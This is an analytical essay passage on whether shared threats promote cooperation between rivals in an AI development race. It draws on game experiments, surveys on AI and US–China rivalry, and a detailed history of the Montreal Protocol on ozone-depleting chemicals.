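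In *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders*, Milinski and Innocenti tested whether a smaller disaster warns people more effectively than a message. They ran the game with 540 students in Nottingham, using the same target and a 90 per cent risk of losing everything. In two of the three versions, every player lost money whenever the group was behind schedule after the second, fourth, sixth or eighth round. The loss was £1 each time in one version and rose from £1 to £16 in the other.

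Players gave more just before these deadlines and less afterwards. Only 21 of the 60 groups that faced the smaller losses avoided all of them, and the 60 groups reached the final target about as often as groups without such losses. This fits Tan's prediction that a warning shot would slow a race only if it led to a change in the payoffs, although these games did not involve a race. The result is less clear for the rising losses, because they also left players with less money to contribute. Three groups lost £29 per player, which made the final target impossible to reach.

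Milinski and Innocenti attributed the failures to free riders who contributed little from the start and made others pay. About 35 per cent of players gave less than their fair share, and a player's first-round contribution was a good predictor of the player's total. But Milinski and Innocenti identified free riders by their total contributions, so groups with more free riders were bound to find the target harder to reach. The link between free riders and failure therefore does not establish why these players gave so little.

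### From students to states

According to the Max Planck Society's *A winning formula for climate change conferences?*, Milinski believes that the game correctly represents the basic interaction at climate talks. Tavoni and colleagues were more cautious, noting that cutting emissions is much more complicated than reaching a known target. Comparisons between versions of the game are more reliable than the success rates. Uncertainty about the threshold reduced contributions in Germany and Australia, and in both single-round and repeated games, so the direction of the effect is well supported. The size of the effect is not well supported, because the chance of avoiding disaster under the widest uncertainty was almost zero in Barrett and Dannenberg's game and 42 per cent in Hurlstone, White and Newell's.

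Small stakes could make these experiments understate or overstate how well governments would cooperate. Students in Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues' experiment took home about €15, and people might gamble with that sum when they would not gamble with a country. But a generous student gives up only a few euros, while a government may have to impose heavy costs on its own voters or industries. The benefits of averting a real disaster may also come much later than a payment in an experiment. Jacquet and colleagues varied when players would receive the money they were protecting. Hurlstone and colleagues' 2016 review reported that 70 per cent of groups succeeded when payment came the next day, 36 per cent when it came after seven weeks, and none when the money went into planting trees to benefit future generations.

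The players also had no need to persuade each other that the danger was real, because the experimenters told everyone the rules and usually checked that they understood them. These games therefore test what people do once they recognise a shared danger, and provide little evidence about whether rival governments would come to recognise the same one.

Two other differences make the games easier than a race. First, when one player gives too little, the others can make up the shortfall, as many of the Nottingham students did, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model of a race, a follower's restraint can't make up for a leader's recklessness. Second, although players may resent a free rider, they lose nothing when someone else finishes richer, because a free rider can't use the €40 against them.

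A prize for the richest player could undo even the cooperation that a known threshold produces. Suppose the threshold in Barrett and Dannenberg's game is known to be 150, and whoever finishes richest also wins a prize, shared equally in a tie. If everyone contributes 15 chips, each finishes with €32.50 plus a tenth of the prize. If one player contributes nothing while the others give 15, the disaster occurs and that player finishes with only €22.75, but wins the whole prize because the others finish with €16.75. That player does better by causing the disaster if the prize is worth more than about €10.83.

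## Experiments on racing rivals, common enemies and threat messages

Players in the collective-risk games lost nothing when another player finished richer. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) gave each player one rival and a prize for beating them.

### Two companies in a race

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people online and paired them. Each player ran an imaginary company developing a technology and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved the company forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved it one and a half. Unsafe development also earned more in each round, with 2.4 points instead of 1 against a safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. A race lasted at least five rounds and then ended at random, after nine rounds on average. The company further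 ahead won 100 points, and tied companies split the prize.

A player who won or tied could suffer a setback that wiped out all their earnings. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. In a race of nine rounds, the rules imply these average earnings:

| Maximum risk | Each player, if both are always safe | Each player, if both are always unsafe | A player who takes one unsafe step against an always-safe rival |
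|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| **60%** | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| **90%** | 59 | 7 | 99 |

A player could win the whole prize by taking just one unsafe step if the rival took none, and that step added little risk even in the 90 per cent version. But in the 60 and 90 per cent versions, two players who kept choosing unsafe development ended up far worse off than two careful players.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance. They expected people to choose safe development more often when the maximum risk was higher, and expected a player's general appetite for risk to predict unsafe choices. Neither prediction held. Unsafe choices were almost exactly as common when the maximum risk was 60 per cent as when it was 90 per cent. The researchers later added a 10 per cent version, which did not differ significantly from the other two after the first round.

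They then searched 2,888 decisions by 338 people for other patterns. The rival's last move was the most reliable predictor of a player's next choice. For a player who was level with the rival and had just chosen safe development, the odds of choosing unsafe development next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. Players who began with an unsafe choice also tended to make more unsafe choices later.

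The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe development, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to unsafe, but this was statistically significant only when the analysis included first-round choices, and barely so even then. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe rival, the pattern was slightly reversed. Nobody predicted these results, so a new experiment is needed to confirm them.

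The risk in this experiment was private, meaning that a setback hit only the player who had taken the risk. The experiment therefore can't show whether the threat of a shared disaster would stop a race. A private loss should deter a selfish player more, because the player can always avoid it by being careful, whereas in Tan's model a shared loss cancels out. Raising the private risk from 60 to 90 per cent nonetheless made no difference, which is discouraging. But some people might hold back to avoid ruining somebody else, and a private risk doesn't endanger the rival. The obvious next step is to run the same race with a setback that wipes out both players, but nobody seems to have published that experiment.

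### Role-playing the AI race

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game in which people act as the American and Chinese governments and as technology companies, all trying to develop transformative AI. Its designers wanted players to learn about catastrophic risks, so these risks are a large part of the game. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) collects the impressions of three facilitators who ran 43 games between 2020 and 2024.

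The facilitators recalled that companies usually ended up racing. Companies stressed safety when talking to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Theft of AI models and algorithms was among the most common events. Companies tended to side with their own governments, and the losing bloc often used military force to stop the other from deploying its system. This use of force is the first danger that Katzke and Futerman derived from racing. Players did agree to slow down and focus on safety, usually after a government intervened, but they found it hard to trust each other, and deception was common. Games that ended well almost always involved coordination between competitors. The facilitators came to believe that a good agreement would often have to guarantee each state's autonomy.

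This is weak evidence about how often real governments would behave in these ways. It rests on three people's memories, there was no comparison group, and the designers had built the game around a race. It is more useful as a list of ways an agreement might fail even when everyone negotiating it has heard about the danger.

### Robbers Cave

The loyalty version of the shared-threat hypothesis has its own line of research, whose most famous study took place at a summer camp in 1954. The psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues brought 22 boys, aged about eleven, to Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma, divided them into two groups, the Eagles and the Rattlers, and kept the groups apart for the first week. Then they held a tournament, with medals and pocketknives for the winners. The boys insulted each other, burned each other's flags and raided each other's cabins. Shared meals and film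 nights only gave them more chances to fight.

The staff next arranged problems that the groups had to solve together. The camp's water supply failed, a truck due to fetch food would not start, and neither group could afford to rent a film alone. The hostility faded over several days. At the end of the tournament, fewer than 10 per cent of the friends each group named were in the other group. By the end of the camp, the figure was 23 per cent for the Eagles and 36 per cent for the Rattlers.

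Sherif called these shared problems "superordinate goals" and preferred them to a common enemy. At an earlier camp he had united two hostile groups by having them play against an outside team, but he thought this only moved the conflict to a larger scale. The University of Mainz's *Unite Against* credits him with coining the term "common enemy" in the 1950s, and cites experiments from 1953 to 2015 in which a common threat reduced prejudice between groups.

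Critics have pointed out that the study was small, the boys were very alike, and there was no second camp for comparison. The adults also strongly influenced the results, and their instructions and hints may have caused some of the hostility that Sherif attributed to the competition. At a camp in 1953, the boys had made friends before the staff divided them. Attempts to set them against each other failed, and Sherif ended that study early.

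The order of events is a bigger problem for applying Robbers Cave to races. The tournament was over before the joint tasks began. An Eagle who helped pull the truck was not giving up a prize to the Rattlers, and both groups wanted their food. The payoffs already favoured cooperation, so the friendships may have resulted from working together rather than caused it. Robbers Cave is good evidence that former rivals can come to like each other, but it doesn't show that rivals will do so while they still have something to win.

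### Why a common enemy might help

De Jaegher's *Common-Enemy Effects* (2021) reviews economic explanations for why people cooperate more against a common enemy, which may be a person, a group or nature. In one set of models, the enemy makes each person's effort more critical. If a wall needs four defenders and there are only four people, nobody can leave the work to the others. This is the payoff version of the hypothesis, and it resembles Barrett's argument about known thresholds. Other work attributes the effect to how people behave in groups, which is closer to the loyalty version.

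The effect of a common enemy can also depend on whether the enemy is intelligent. Suppose several neighbours are deciding whether to lock their doors, and a burglar can see which doors are unlocked. Anyone who leaves a door unlocked becomes the target, so each neighbour has a strong reason to lock up. A flood does not choose its victims this way. De Jaegher and Hoyer (2016) modelled this difference in *Collective action and the common enemy effect* and found that an intelligent attacker changes the outcome only if it can see who is undefended and cannot commit to attacking at random. Even then, joint defence becomes more likely only under some conditions. A dangerous technology also differs from the burglar in that the rivals are building the danger themselves.

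Experiments support the idea that a common threat changes whom people count as "us". *Unite against* (Flade, Klar and Imhoff, 2019) reports four studies with 596 people in the United States, Germany and Israel. Participants saw a series of speakers and later had to remember who had said what. Flade explained in an account for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that somebody who confuses one Arab speaker with another, but never with a Jewish speaker, is sorting people by ethnicity. When the speakers talked about a common threat such as terrorism or disease, participants made fewer mistakes of this kind. The effect appeared for race, for gender, and for Jews and Arabs in Israel.

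The effect appeared even when the participants were not under threat themselves and the speakers had no common goal. But this is a result about perception, and nobody in these studies had to give anything up. In the payoff tables, loyalty ended the prisoner's dilemma only when each captain gave the other's payoff more than a third of the weight they gave their own. We can't tell from a change in memory errors whether anyone has come to care that much about a rival.

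Studies that measured cooperation found that a common threat can also drive groups apart. In *Global Crisis Frame Matters for Unity* (2024), Miao, Liu and colleagues described wars, air pollution and climate change to 840 people as threats either to resources or to safety. Describing a crisis as a threat to safety increased cooperation between groups, while describing it as a threat to resources reduced cooperation, apparently because people then looked after their own group. *Perceived Resource Scarcity Moderates the Effect of a Common Threat*, a separate set of studies by Miao, Liu and colleagues, found that pandemics and earthquakes promoted cooperation when people thought resources were plentiful. *Opposing and Promoting Effects* (2025) adds that the groups' existing relations influence whether a common threat helps or hurts.

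These results weaken the hope that fear of AI will unite rivals. A warning about losing control of AI describes a threat to safety, but rivals also compete for chips, skilled researchers and markets. A government that thinks mainly about those may respond to the warning by protecting its own interests.

### Who exaggerates a threat

If common threats make people cooperate, some people will be tempted to invent them. Barclay and Benard (2013), in *Who Cries Wolf, and When?*, studied this temptation in groups of three. In each of 20 rounds, one player received 80 lab dollars and the other two received 50. All three could contribute to a group fund, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.5 and shared equally. Each round also carried a random risk that the group would fail and everyone would lose their earnings from that round and the previous one. Every dollar in the fund reduced this risk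 by half a percentage point.

No player knew the true risk. They saw an announced figure, and before it appeared each player could secretly pay to raise or lower it by five points per dollar, which did not change the true risk. The players also competed for the richer position. If the two poorer players together kept more money than the richer one, one of them took over that position.

Players almost always paid to make the threat look worse. On average, the richer player spent $2 a round on this and each poorer player spent $0.45. Exaggeration raised contributions even though everyone knew that announcements could be altered. Spending $2 raised the announced risk by ten points, which led the two poorer players to contribute about $3.10 more between them. The richer player got back only $1.55 of that through the fund, but exaggerating still helped that player stay ahead, because it left the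 rivals with $3.10 less to compete with and cost the richer player only $2. Exaggeration did not significantly improve the group's overall earnings. Players who contributed little tended to exaggerate more.

In a second experiment, with 96 people, Barclay and Benard compared this game with one in which the richer position changed hands at random. The table gives the share of their money that players spent on exaggerating the threat.

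| | Richer player | Poorer players |
|---|---|---|
| **Players compete for the position** | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| **The position changes at random** | 1.7% | 1.2% |

This experiment comes closer to a race with a shared disaster than the one with two companies, because the players competed for an advantage while facing a common danger. Competition made them less safe. They contributed 38 per cent of their money when the position was open to competition and 50 per cent when it was not, and their groups failed in 24 per cent of rounds with competition and 15 per cent without it. A higher announced risk still raised contributions, but the threat need not have made players more loyal. They had a selfish reason to contribute, since money they kept was worth less if the group was likely to fail. Also, unlike racing, keeping money back did not create the danger.

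Critics often accuse politicians of exaggerating threats, but *Effects of social vs asocial threats on group cooperation* notes that such charges are difficult to prove. Listeners have the same difficulty when the head of a leading AI company warns of catastrophe, and a competitor must judge whether the warning is sincere, self-serving or both. Barclay and Benard's experiment is a reason to give more weight to warnings that leave the speaker worse off.

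### Messages about AI and China

The most direct test of threat framing in the AI race is a survey experiment in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, published in 2019 by a research group on AI governance. All the respondents were American, and all of them first read that an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles:

- **Staying ahead:** a national security official said that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China.
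- **Danger:** the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- **Common humanity:** the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI, even if that made the arms race worse, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some advantages.

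The danger article reduced agreement with military investment by 27 per cent, but none of the articles had a clear effect on support for cooperation. The common-humanity article contained the same warning about war and had no clear effect on either answer. The appeal to common humanity therefore added nothing, although people may also have reacted differently to Musk and Hawking. Many respondents saw no conflict between cooperation and military investment. Among those who wanted cooperation with China, 29 per cent also wanted more military investment. GovAI suggested that a message about the dangers of an arms race has to explain that one policy can undermine the other.

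In *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, 42 people from an online community interested in AI risk estimated the chances of cooperation between the United States and China over the next hundred years. About half first imagined being an American president who learns that China is about to hand control of its military to a self-improving AI. They put the chance of a robust mutual pause at 19 per cent and of mutual inspections at 28 per cent, compared with 13 and 23 per cent in the other group. But 38 per cent of them also authorised a military strike on China. The sample is too small to provide strong evidence, and two other experiments, with 79 Americans in total, did not significantly change support for cooperation.

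A threat can unite people on one side of a rivalry by making the other side the enemy. *Do external threats increase bipartisanship in the United States?* (2025) tested warnings about China from either Joe Biden or Donald Trump. Democrats and Republicans shifted their views on foreign policy in similar ways, but they did not become less hostile to each other. Even if the warnings had reduced that hostility, they would have done so by deepening the division between the United States and China.

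*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries and found, contrary to its hypothesis, that those who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military use. The survey can't show why, but perhaps people who think AI is powerful enough to be dangerous also think their own army should have it.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of imaginary AI regulations. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety before innovation, and those who thought AI was risky preferred safety more strongly. In Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom, people also preferred international rules to national ones. Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference, so support for international rules was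 weakest in the two countries furthest ahead in AI.

Polls about slowing down AI development have had mixed results. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reported that most of 2,702 American voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, described a Politico poll in which 63 per cent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43 per cent said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead, and three times as many thought China was ahead as thought the United States was.

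Swartz and Politico both asked about slowing down while China might not, which is the cell in the payoff tables where one side holds back and the other races. Someone could sensibly reject that and still support an agreement under which both sides hold back. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) also found that people who knew more about AI were no more or less worried about China leading in it. RAND took this to mean that the worry is mostly about China. If so, better information about the dangers of AI may not reduce it.

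### Can talk of a race start one?

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, argued that calling AI development a race is risky in itself, apart from the dangers of an actual race. They warned of corner-cutting on safety and governance and a greater risk of conflict.

In the trust game, words alone could do this. Suppose each halibut captain sees a 60 per cent chance that the other will hold back, above the 50 per cent that restraint requires, and then politicians on each side announce that a race is on. If the captains' estimates fall to 40 per cent, both race, and each can point to the other's racing as proof that the politicians were right. In a prisoner's dilemma, such beliefs make no difference, but the speeches could still do harm if they made the prize seem larger than it was. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh's argument is therefore strongest if restraint was possible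 to begin with.

Keeping quiet about a race is also risky if the race is real, since a government that fails to notice it may lose. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh acknowledged that the rhetoric partly reflected real changes, such as China's ambitious national goals and companies' competition for researchers. But exaggeration has sped up races before, as when the United States overestimated the number of Soviet missiles.

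*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) argues that the AI race can become global cooperation only if people stop thinking in terms of in-groups and out-groups. Xiao, writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in *Beyond the AI Race* that the language of a race is changing how officials, companies and the public in both countries understand their relationship.

People often use the race as an argument against regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's head, told the US Senate in 2018 that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave America behind China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who wanted to beat China by outracing it and not by adopting "European-style regulations". It also describes how President Trump rescinded his predecessor's order on AI safeguards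 in 2025 and called for a plan to sustain American dominance. These examples can't establish how much the race argument changed what the government did, because Zuckerberg had a company to protect and politicians who dislike regulation may have opposed it anyway.

Such arguments may not affect policy mainly through public opinion. GovAI's article about staying ahead of China had no clear effect on ordinary Americans, and Lundgren and Tallberg found that American policy was further from public preferences than European or Chinese policy was, even when they counted only American respondents. A message could therefore persuade many people without affecting policy, or it could influence policy by persuading a few officials.

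Nobody seems to have run a good experiment on either possibility. GovAI told even its comparison group that an arms race was beginning, so its results can't show the effect of race language. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues found in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* that people supported AI less after reading about it as a "Pandora's box" than after reading about it as social progress, but the questions covered developing, funding and banning AI, not cooperating with a rival. A better survey would show the same messages to people in both countries, leave out the word "race" for some of them, and ask about a slowdown that binds both sides. Testing the effect on policy would be much harder, because researchers would have to give different messages to comparable groups of officials and then track their decisions.

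## The ozone treaty

Supporters of the shared-threat hypothesis cite the Montreal Protocol more often than any other treaty. It limits chemicals that destroy ozone. A thin layer of ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise damage crops and cause more skin cancer and cataracts. The main chemicals destroying it were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies used in spray cans, refrigerators, air conditioners and foam, and to clean electronics. CFCs were cheap, stable, and neither poisonous nor flammable, and for decades nobody suspected they were harmful.

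### Thirteen years of argument

Two chemists in California, Molina and Rowland, gave the first warning in *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes* (1974). They argued that CFCs last long enough to drift up to the ozone layer, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone in a chain reaction without being used up.

An executive of DuPont, the largest CFC producer, told a Senate panel that the theory that CFCs deplete ozone was "purely speculative". American shoppers nevertheless cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) pointed out that skin cancer is easy to picture and that giving up spray cans is little hardship. In 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned CFCs from all but essential aerosols, and American production of CFC sprays fell by nearly 95 per cent. Canada, Norway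 and Sweden also restricted CFC aerosols.

The European Community relied mostly on voluntary codes. Its public was less worried, its industry warned that tens of thousands of jobs were at risk, and Britain earned foreign currency by exporting CFCs. As American use fell, Europe became the larger emitter. Years later, Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, testified to the US Senate about how close European governments were to their chemical companies. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005), he recalled finding an official Community instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, a French producer.

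In 1983 the United States asked other countries to ban CFC aerosols. A ban would have required almost no change from Americans, who had already given them up. Europe refused. In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which provided for research, monitoring and cooperation. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* reports that many people were disappointed because the convention did not limit CFCs.

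Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Halley Bay in Antarctica was about 40 per cent lower than in the 1960s. The region of thinned ozone, soon known as the ozone hole, grew to the size of the United States. Formal talks on cuts began in December 1986 and ended in Montreal on 16 September 1987.

### What governments agreed, and how many of them

The Montreal Protocol covered five CFCs and three halons, which are related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. It had four main provisions:

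- **Cuts:** industrial countries would freeze CFCs at 1986 levels, then cut them by 20 per cent from 1993 and by 50 per cent from 1998. They would freeze halons from 1992.
- **Developing countries:** these could increase their use up to a limit for ten years, and then had another ten years to halve it.
- **Trade:** members would stop importing the controlled chemicals from countries outside the treaty.
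- **Entry into force:** the treaty would start once at least 11 countries had ratified it, provided they accounted for two-thirds of world use in 1986.

The 50 per cent cut was a compromise. The United States had proposed 95 per cent, and the European Community wanted only a freeze.

News reports sometimes claim that the whole world agreed to this at once. Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Says Ozone Layer Slowly Healing, Hole to Mend by 2066*, for example, says that "every nation in the world" agreed more than 35 years ago to stop producing the chemicals. In fact, just over 60 countries attended the Montreal meeting, and 24 of them signed that day, along with the European Community. Wikipedia's *Ozone Layer Protection* gives 46 signatories, a figure that includes those who signed during the following year. China and India were not among them. The treaty now has 198 parties, but membership did not become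 universal until 2009. The original signatories had also agreed only to halve their use of CFCs, and the treaty became much stricter later:

| Meeting | Main changes |
|---|---|
| **London, 1990** | Industrial countries would end CFC production by 2000 and pay into a fund for poorer countries |
| **Copenhagen, 1992** | The deadline moved forward to 1996, and the treaty began to limit HCFCs, the first substitutes for CFCs |
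| **Kigali, 2016** | Countries would gradually reduce HFCs, the next generation of substitutes |

HFCs do not harm the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. The WMO, the UN's weather agency, reports that 164 parties have ratified the Kigali Amendment and expects it to prevent up to 0.5°C of warming by the end of the century.

### How much the ozone hole mattered

A popular explanation for the treaty is that the ozone hole frightened governments into acting. IISD's history says that the hole's discovery spurred on the Montreal agreement, and Sunstein quotes a study that found the discovery "dramatically transformed the politics" of the negotiations.

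Benedick, by contrast, recalled that most scientists treated the hole as an anomaly during the talks. Their models could not reproduce it, and it might have had natural causes. Thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically significant loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, where most people in industrial countries live, and the models predicted no global loss for at least another 20 years at existing emission levels. David Fahey, an atmospheric scientist who took part in research flights into the hole in 1987, told E&E News, in *How the Montreal Protocol helped save the climate*, that there were several competing theories at the time. The flights produced the pivotal evidence that chlorine was responsible, but scientists did not announce the first results until about two weeks after the treaty was signed.

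The order of events mostly supports Benedick. The United States was already asking for international controls in 1983, and governments adopted the Vienna Convention before anyone had published the Antarctic measurements. The European Community knew about the hole throughout the Montreal talks and still wanted only a freeze. But fear of the hole could have influenced politicians and companies before scientists had established its cause. Benedick was also urging senators to act on environmental dangers before the proof was complete, and his account suited that argument.

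Proof that CFCs were to blame came on 15 March 1988, when the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, published its findings. The panel also found that ozone had thinned slightly over North America, Europe, China and Japan. DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, had told senators on 4 March that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts, but on 24 March the company announced that it would stop making CFCs. Benedick recounted elsewhere that governments then moved quickly to strengthen the treaty. By 1990 the European Community, which had resisted a 50 per cent cut, was pressing for a complete phase-out.

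DuPont's reversal is the best evidence in the ozone story that recognising a danger changes behaviour. Substitutes improved between 1987 and 1990, which may account for part of Europe's change of mind, but DuPont reversed its position in less than three weeks. By the time the proof persuaded it, however, DuPont had already accepted international limits and was working on replacements it could sell instead.

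It is harder to credit the treaty to fear of skin cancer. Americans had worried about skin cancer since the 1970s, when international talks made no progress, and Europeans faced much the same risk but were less concerned. The fear does help explain why the United States acted early. Warnings of a larger catastrophe were less effective. In 1985 American officials emphasised a new theory that ozone might suddenly collapse, and European leaders accused them of "scare-mongering". Europeans later suspected that American companies had secretly developed substitutes and stood to gain from a ban. As in Barclay and Benard's experiment, the listeners had reason to wonder what the speaker would gain from the warning.

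The hole also revealed a previously unknown threshold. Chlorine over Antarctica had risen from a natural level of 0.6 parts per billion to about three times that without visibly affecting ozone. Once it passed 2 parts per billion, springtime ozone collapsed. Barrett's theory of thresholds cannot explain the treaty, because countries can't coordinate to stay below a limit they discover only after crossing it.

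### What the United States expected to gain

Sunstein argued that the treaty succeeded mainly because the United States expected to gain so much from it. EPA compared three policies, with costs and benefits to the United States in billions of 1985 dollars:

| | Benefits | Costs | Ozone loss by 2050 | Ozone loss by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No controls** | – | – | 15.7% | 50% |
| **United States cuts alone** | 1,373 | 21 | 10.4% | 49% |
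| **Montreal Protocol** | 3,575 | 21 | 1.9% | 1.2% |

Most of the benefits came from preventing skin cancer. The EPA expected ozone loss to cause more than five million skin cancer deaths among Americans by 2165 if nobody acted, and 200,000 if countries halved their use of CFCs.

On these figures, the United States would gain $65 for every dollar it spent even if no other country did anything. But acting alone would only delay the damage, because developing countries were expected to use more and more CFCs. By 2100 the ozone layer would be in almost the same state as if the United States had done nothing. The government therefore had good reason to cut its own country's use and an even better reason to want other countries to do the same.

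The estimates leave out the case in which free riding might have benefited the United States, where other countries cut CFCs and it did not. American cuts were worth $1,373 billion if nobody else acted and cost $21 billion, so free riding would have been the better choice only if other countries' cuts had removed more than 98 per cent of the value of America's own. This seems very unlikely for one of the largest users of CFCs, so Sunstein was probably right that the United States did not face a prisoner's dilemma.

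He was less clear about when the estimates made a difference. EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) was finished almost a year after the signing, but officials used earlier versions during the talks. By May 1987, EPA's figures implied that a freeze followed by a 20 per cent cut would save about 993,000 American lives among people born by 2075. A further 30 per cent cut would save another 79,000. Even this second step had an estimated value of $106 billion, five times the $21 billion that EPA expected the whole treaty to cost.

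These numbers mattered because the Reagan administration was divided. Opponents of strict controls suggested that Americans could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses, and they tried to have Benedick dismissed. The President's Council of Economic Advisers then found that the value of the lives saved far exceeded the cost of controls, however the cost was estimated. Benedick called this study "a major break" in a passage of his book that Sunstein quotes. President Reagan chose strong controls. The United States had been asking for deep cuts since the talks opened in 1986, so the study rescued an existing American position.

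Europe is a problem for Sunstein's explanation. Europeans were about as vulnerable to skin cancer as Americans, so their governments should have wanted controls too, and Barrett calculated that every industrial country would have gained by acting alone. Yet European governments resisted controls for years. Sunstein's answer is that governments act on the costs and benefits they perceive, and that European governments listened to companies with exports to protect. This is plausible, but it means that governments had to recognise the payoffs before acting on them, and European governments were slower to do so than the American one. Daniel Magraw, in a reply published with Sunstein's 2011 version of the article, criticised cost-benefit analysis as unreliable and thought that governments might also have other motives.

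The figures were rough. Sunstein also presented worldwide estimates based on a 1997 Canadian study, which put the number of skin-cancer deaths avoided by 2060 at 333,500. EPA's estimate of five million American deaths avoided covers a much longer period, but the gap is still enormous. The case for the treaty did not depend on how many deaths it prevented. In the Canadian figures, it prevented $459 billion of damage to fisheries, farming and materials alone, nearly twice its worldwide cost of $235 billion.

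### DuPont and the substitutes

A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, so governments had few producers to regulate or win over. The industry was already concentrated in the 1970s, though, when the same companies helped block an agreement. Concentration can make a treaty easier to reach once producers want one, but it doesn't explain why they changed their minds.

American industry changed its position in September 1986, three months before the formal talks began and early enough to influence the treaty. The Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a coalition of about 500 producers and users, announced that it would accept international controls. DuPont then supported a freeze, although it still denied any immediate danger.

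Sunstein considered several reasons. CFCs were not especially profitable, and DuPont may have been concerned about its reputation. American companies had also lost much of their aerosol market in 1978, so they had less to lose from a treaty than their European competitors and more practice at finding alternatives. If the United States was going to regulate CFCs further, American companies would prefer the same rules to apply to everyone. DuPont warned that without broad participation, production would move to countries outside the treaty.

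Europeans suspected that the Americans had substitutes ready to sell. American companies had made some progress, but Benedick said that the cuts agreed in 1987 went beyond what the best available technology could achieve. Much of the progress came afterwards. Four months after the signing, several hundred industry representatives attended a trade fair in Washington for CFC substitutes. The telecommunications company AT&T, working with a small firm in Florida, announced that it could clean circuit boards with a chemical from citrus fruit. Other users found ways to do without CFCs entirely.

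The prospect of substitutes therefore made the treaty easier to sign, and the treaty gave companies a reason to develop them. Falkner (2005) described how leading producers such as DuPont and Britain's Imperial Chemical Industries first opposed controls, later supported them, and then entered a global race to supply the replacements. By 1990 Imperial Chemical Industries saw a phase-out as a commercial opportunity, and British policy had changed too.

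### Bringing in poorer countries

Early in the negotiations, an Indian diplomat told Benedick, "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution." Countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had produced more than 90 per cent of its CFCs. Sunstein added that skin cancer from ozone loss mainly threatens people with light skin, so many developing countries had less to gain from a treaty. But their use of CFCs was growing, and the treaty would eventually have failed if they had not joined.

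Governments used trade restrictions and payments to bring other countries into the treaty. The 1987 text included the restrictions, and the ban on imports from countries outside the treaty took effect in 1990. The restrictions addressed DuPont's worry about production moving abroad, though they can't explain why the United States wanted a treaty. They also made staying out more costly as more countries joined, as in the theory of trade penalties. In an interview published by ADST, an American archive of diplomatic history, one American official recalled being responsible for the articles on cuts, trade and developing countries.

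The Foreign Service Journal (2010) dates the fund to the London meeting of 1990, so it can't have persuaded anyone to sign in 1987, although Sunstein described it together with the original treaty. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, which suggests the money mattered to them. But the import ban began in the same year as the fund, so the dates don't show which had more influence. India had reason to care about both.

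Donors could easily afford this. Between 1991 and 2005 they pledged $2.1 billion, less than 0.1 per cent of what the EPA had expected the United States alone to gain from the treaty. They were still contributing in November 2026, when the treaty's Ozone Secretariat announced an agreement on $695 million for the next three years, with $360 million in new money and the rest left over from earlier contributions.

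### A secret source of CFC-11

Countries have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Missed deadlines have usually led to negotiation. When Russia announced in 1995 that it could not stop making CFCs on time, the other parties restricted its exports and donors paid to close its CFC factories, which shut by the end of 2000.

The most serious known violation was secret and involved CFC-11, a gas once widely used to make insulating foam. Countries report their own production of controlled chemicals, and by 2010 reported production of CFC-11 was close to zero. But scientists also measure the gas in the air at remote stations around the world. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that since 2012 the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere had been falling only about half as fast as before. They calculated that emissions had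 risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 per cent. Old refrigerators and buildings still leak CFC-11, but not enough to explain the increase, so somebody was probably making it again.

Measurements in Hawaii suggested that the CFC-11 emissions came from eastern Asia. A campaign group, the Environmental Investigation Agency, then contacted foam manufacturers in China, and 18 companies in ten provinces admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

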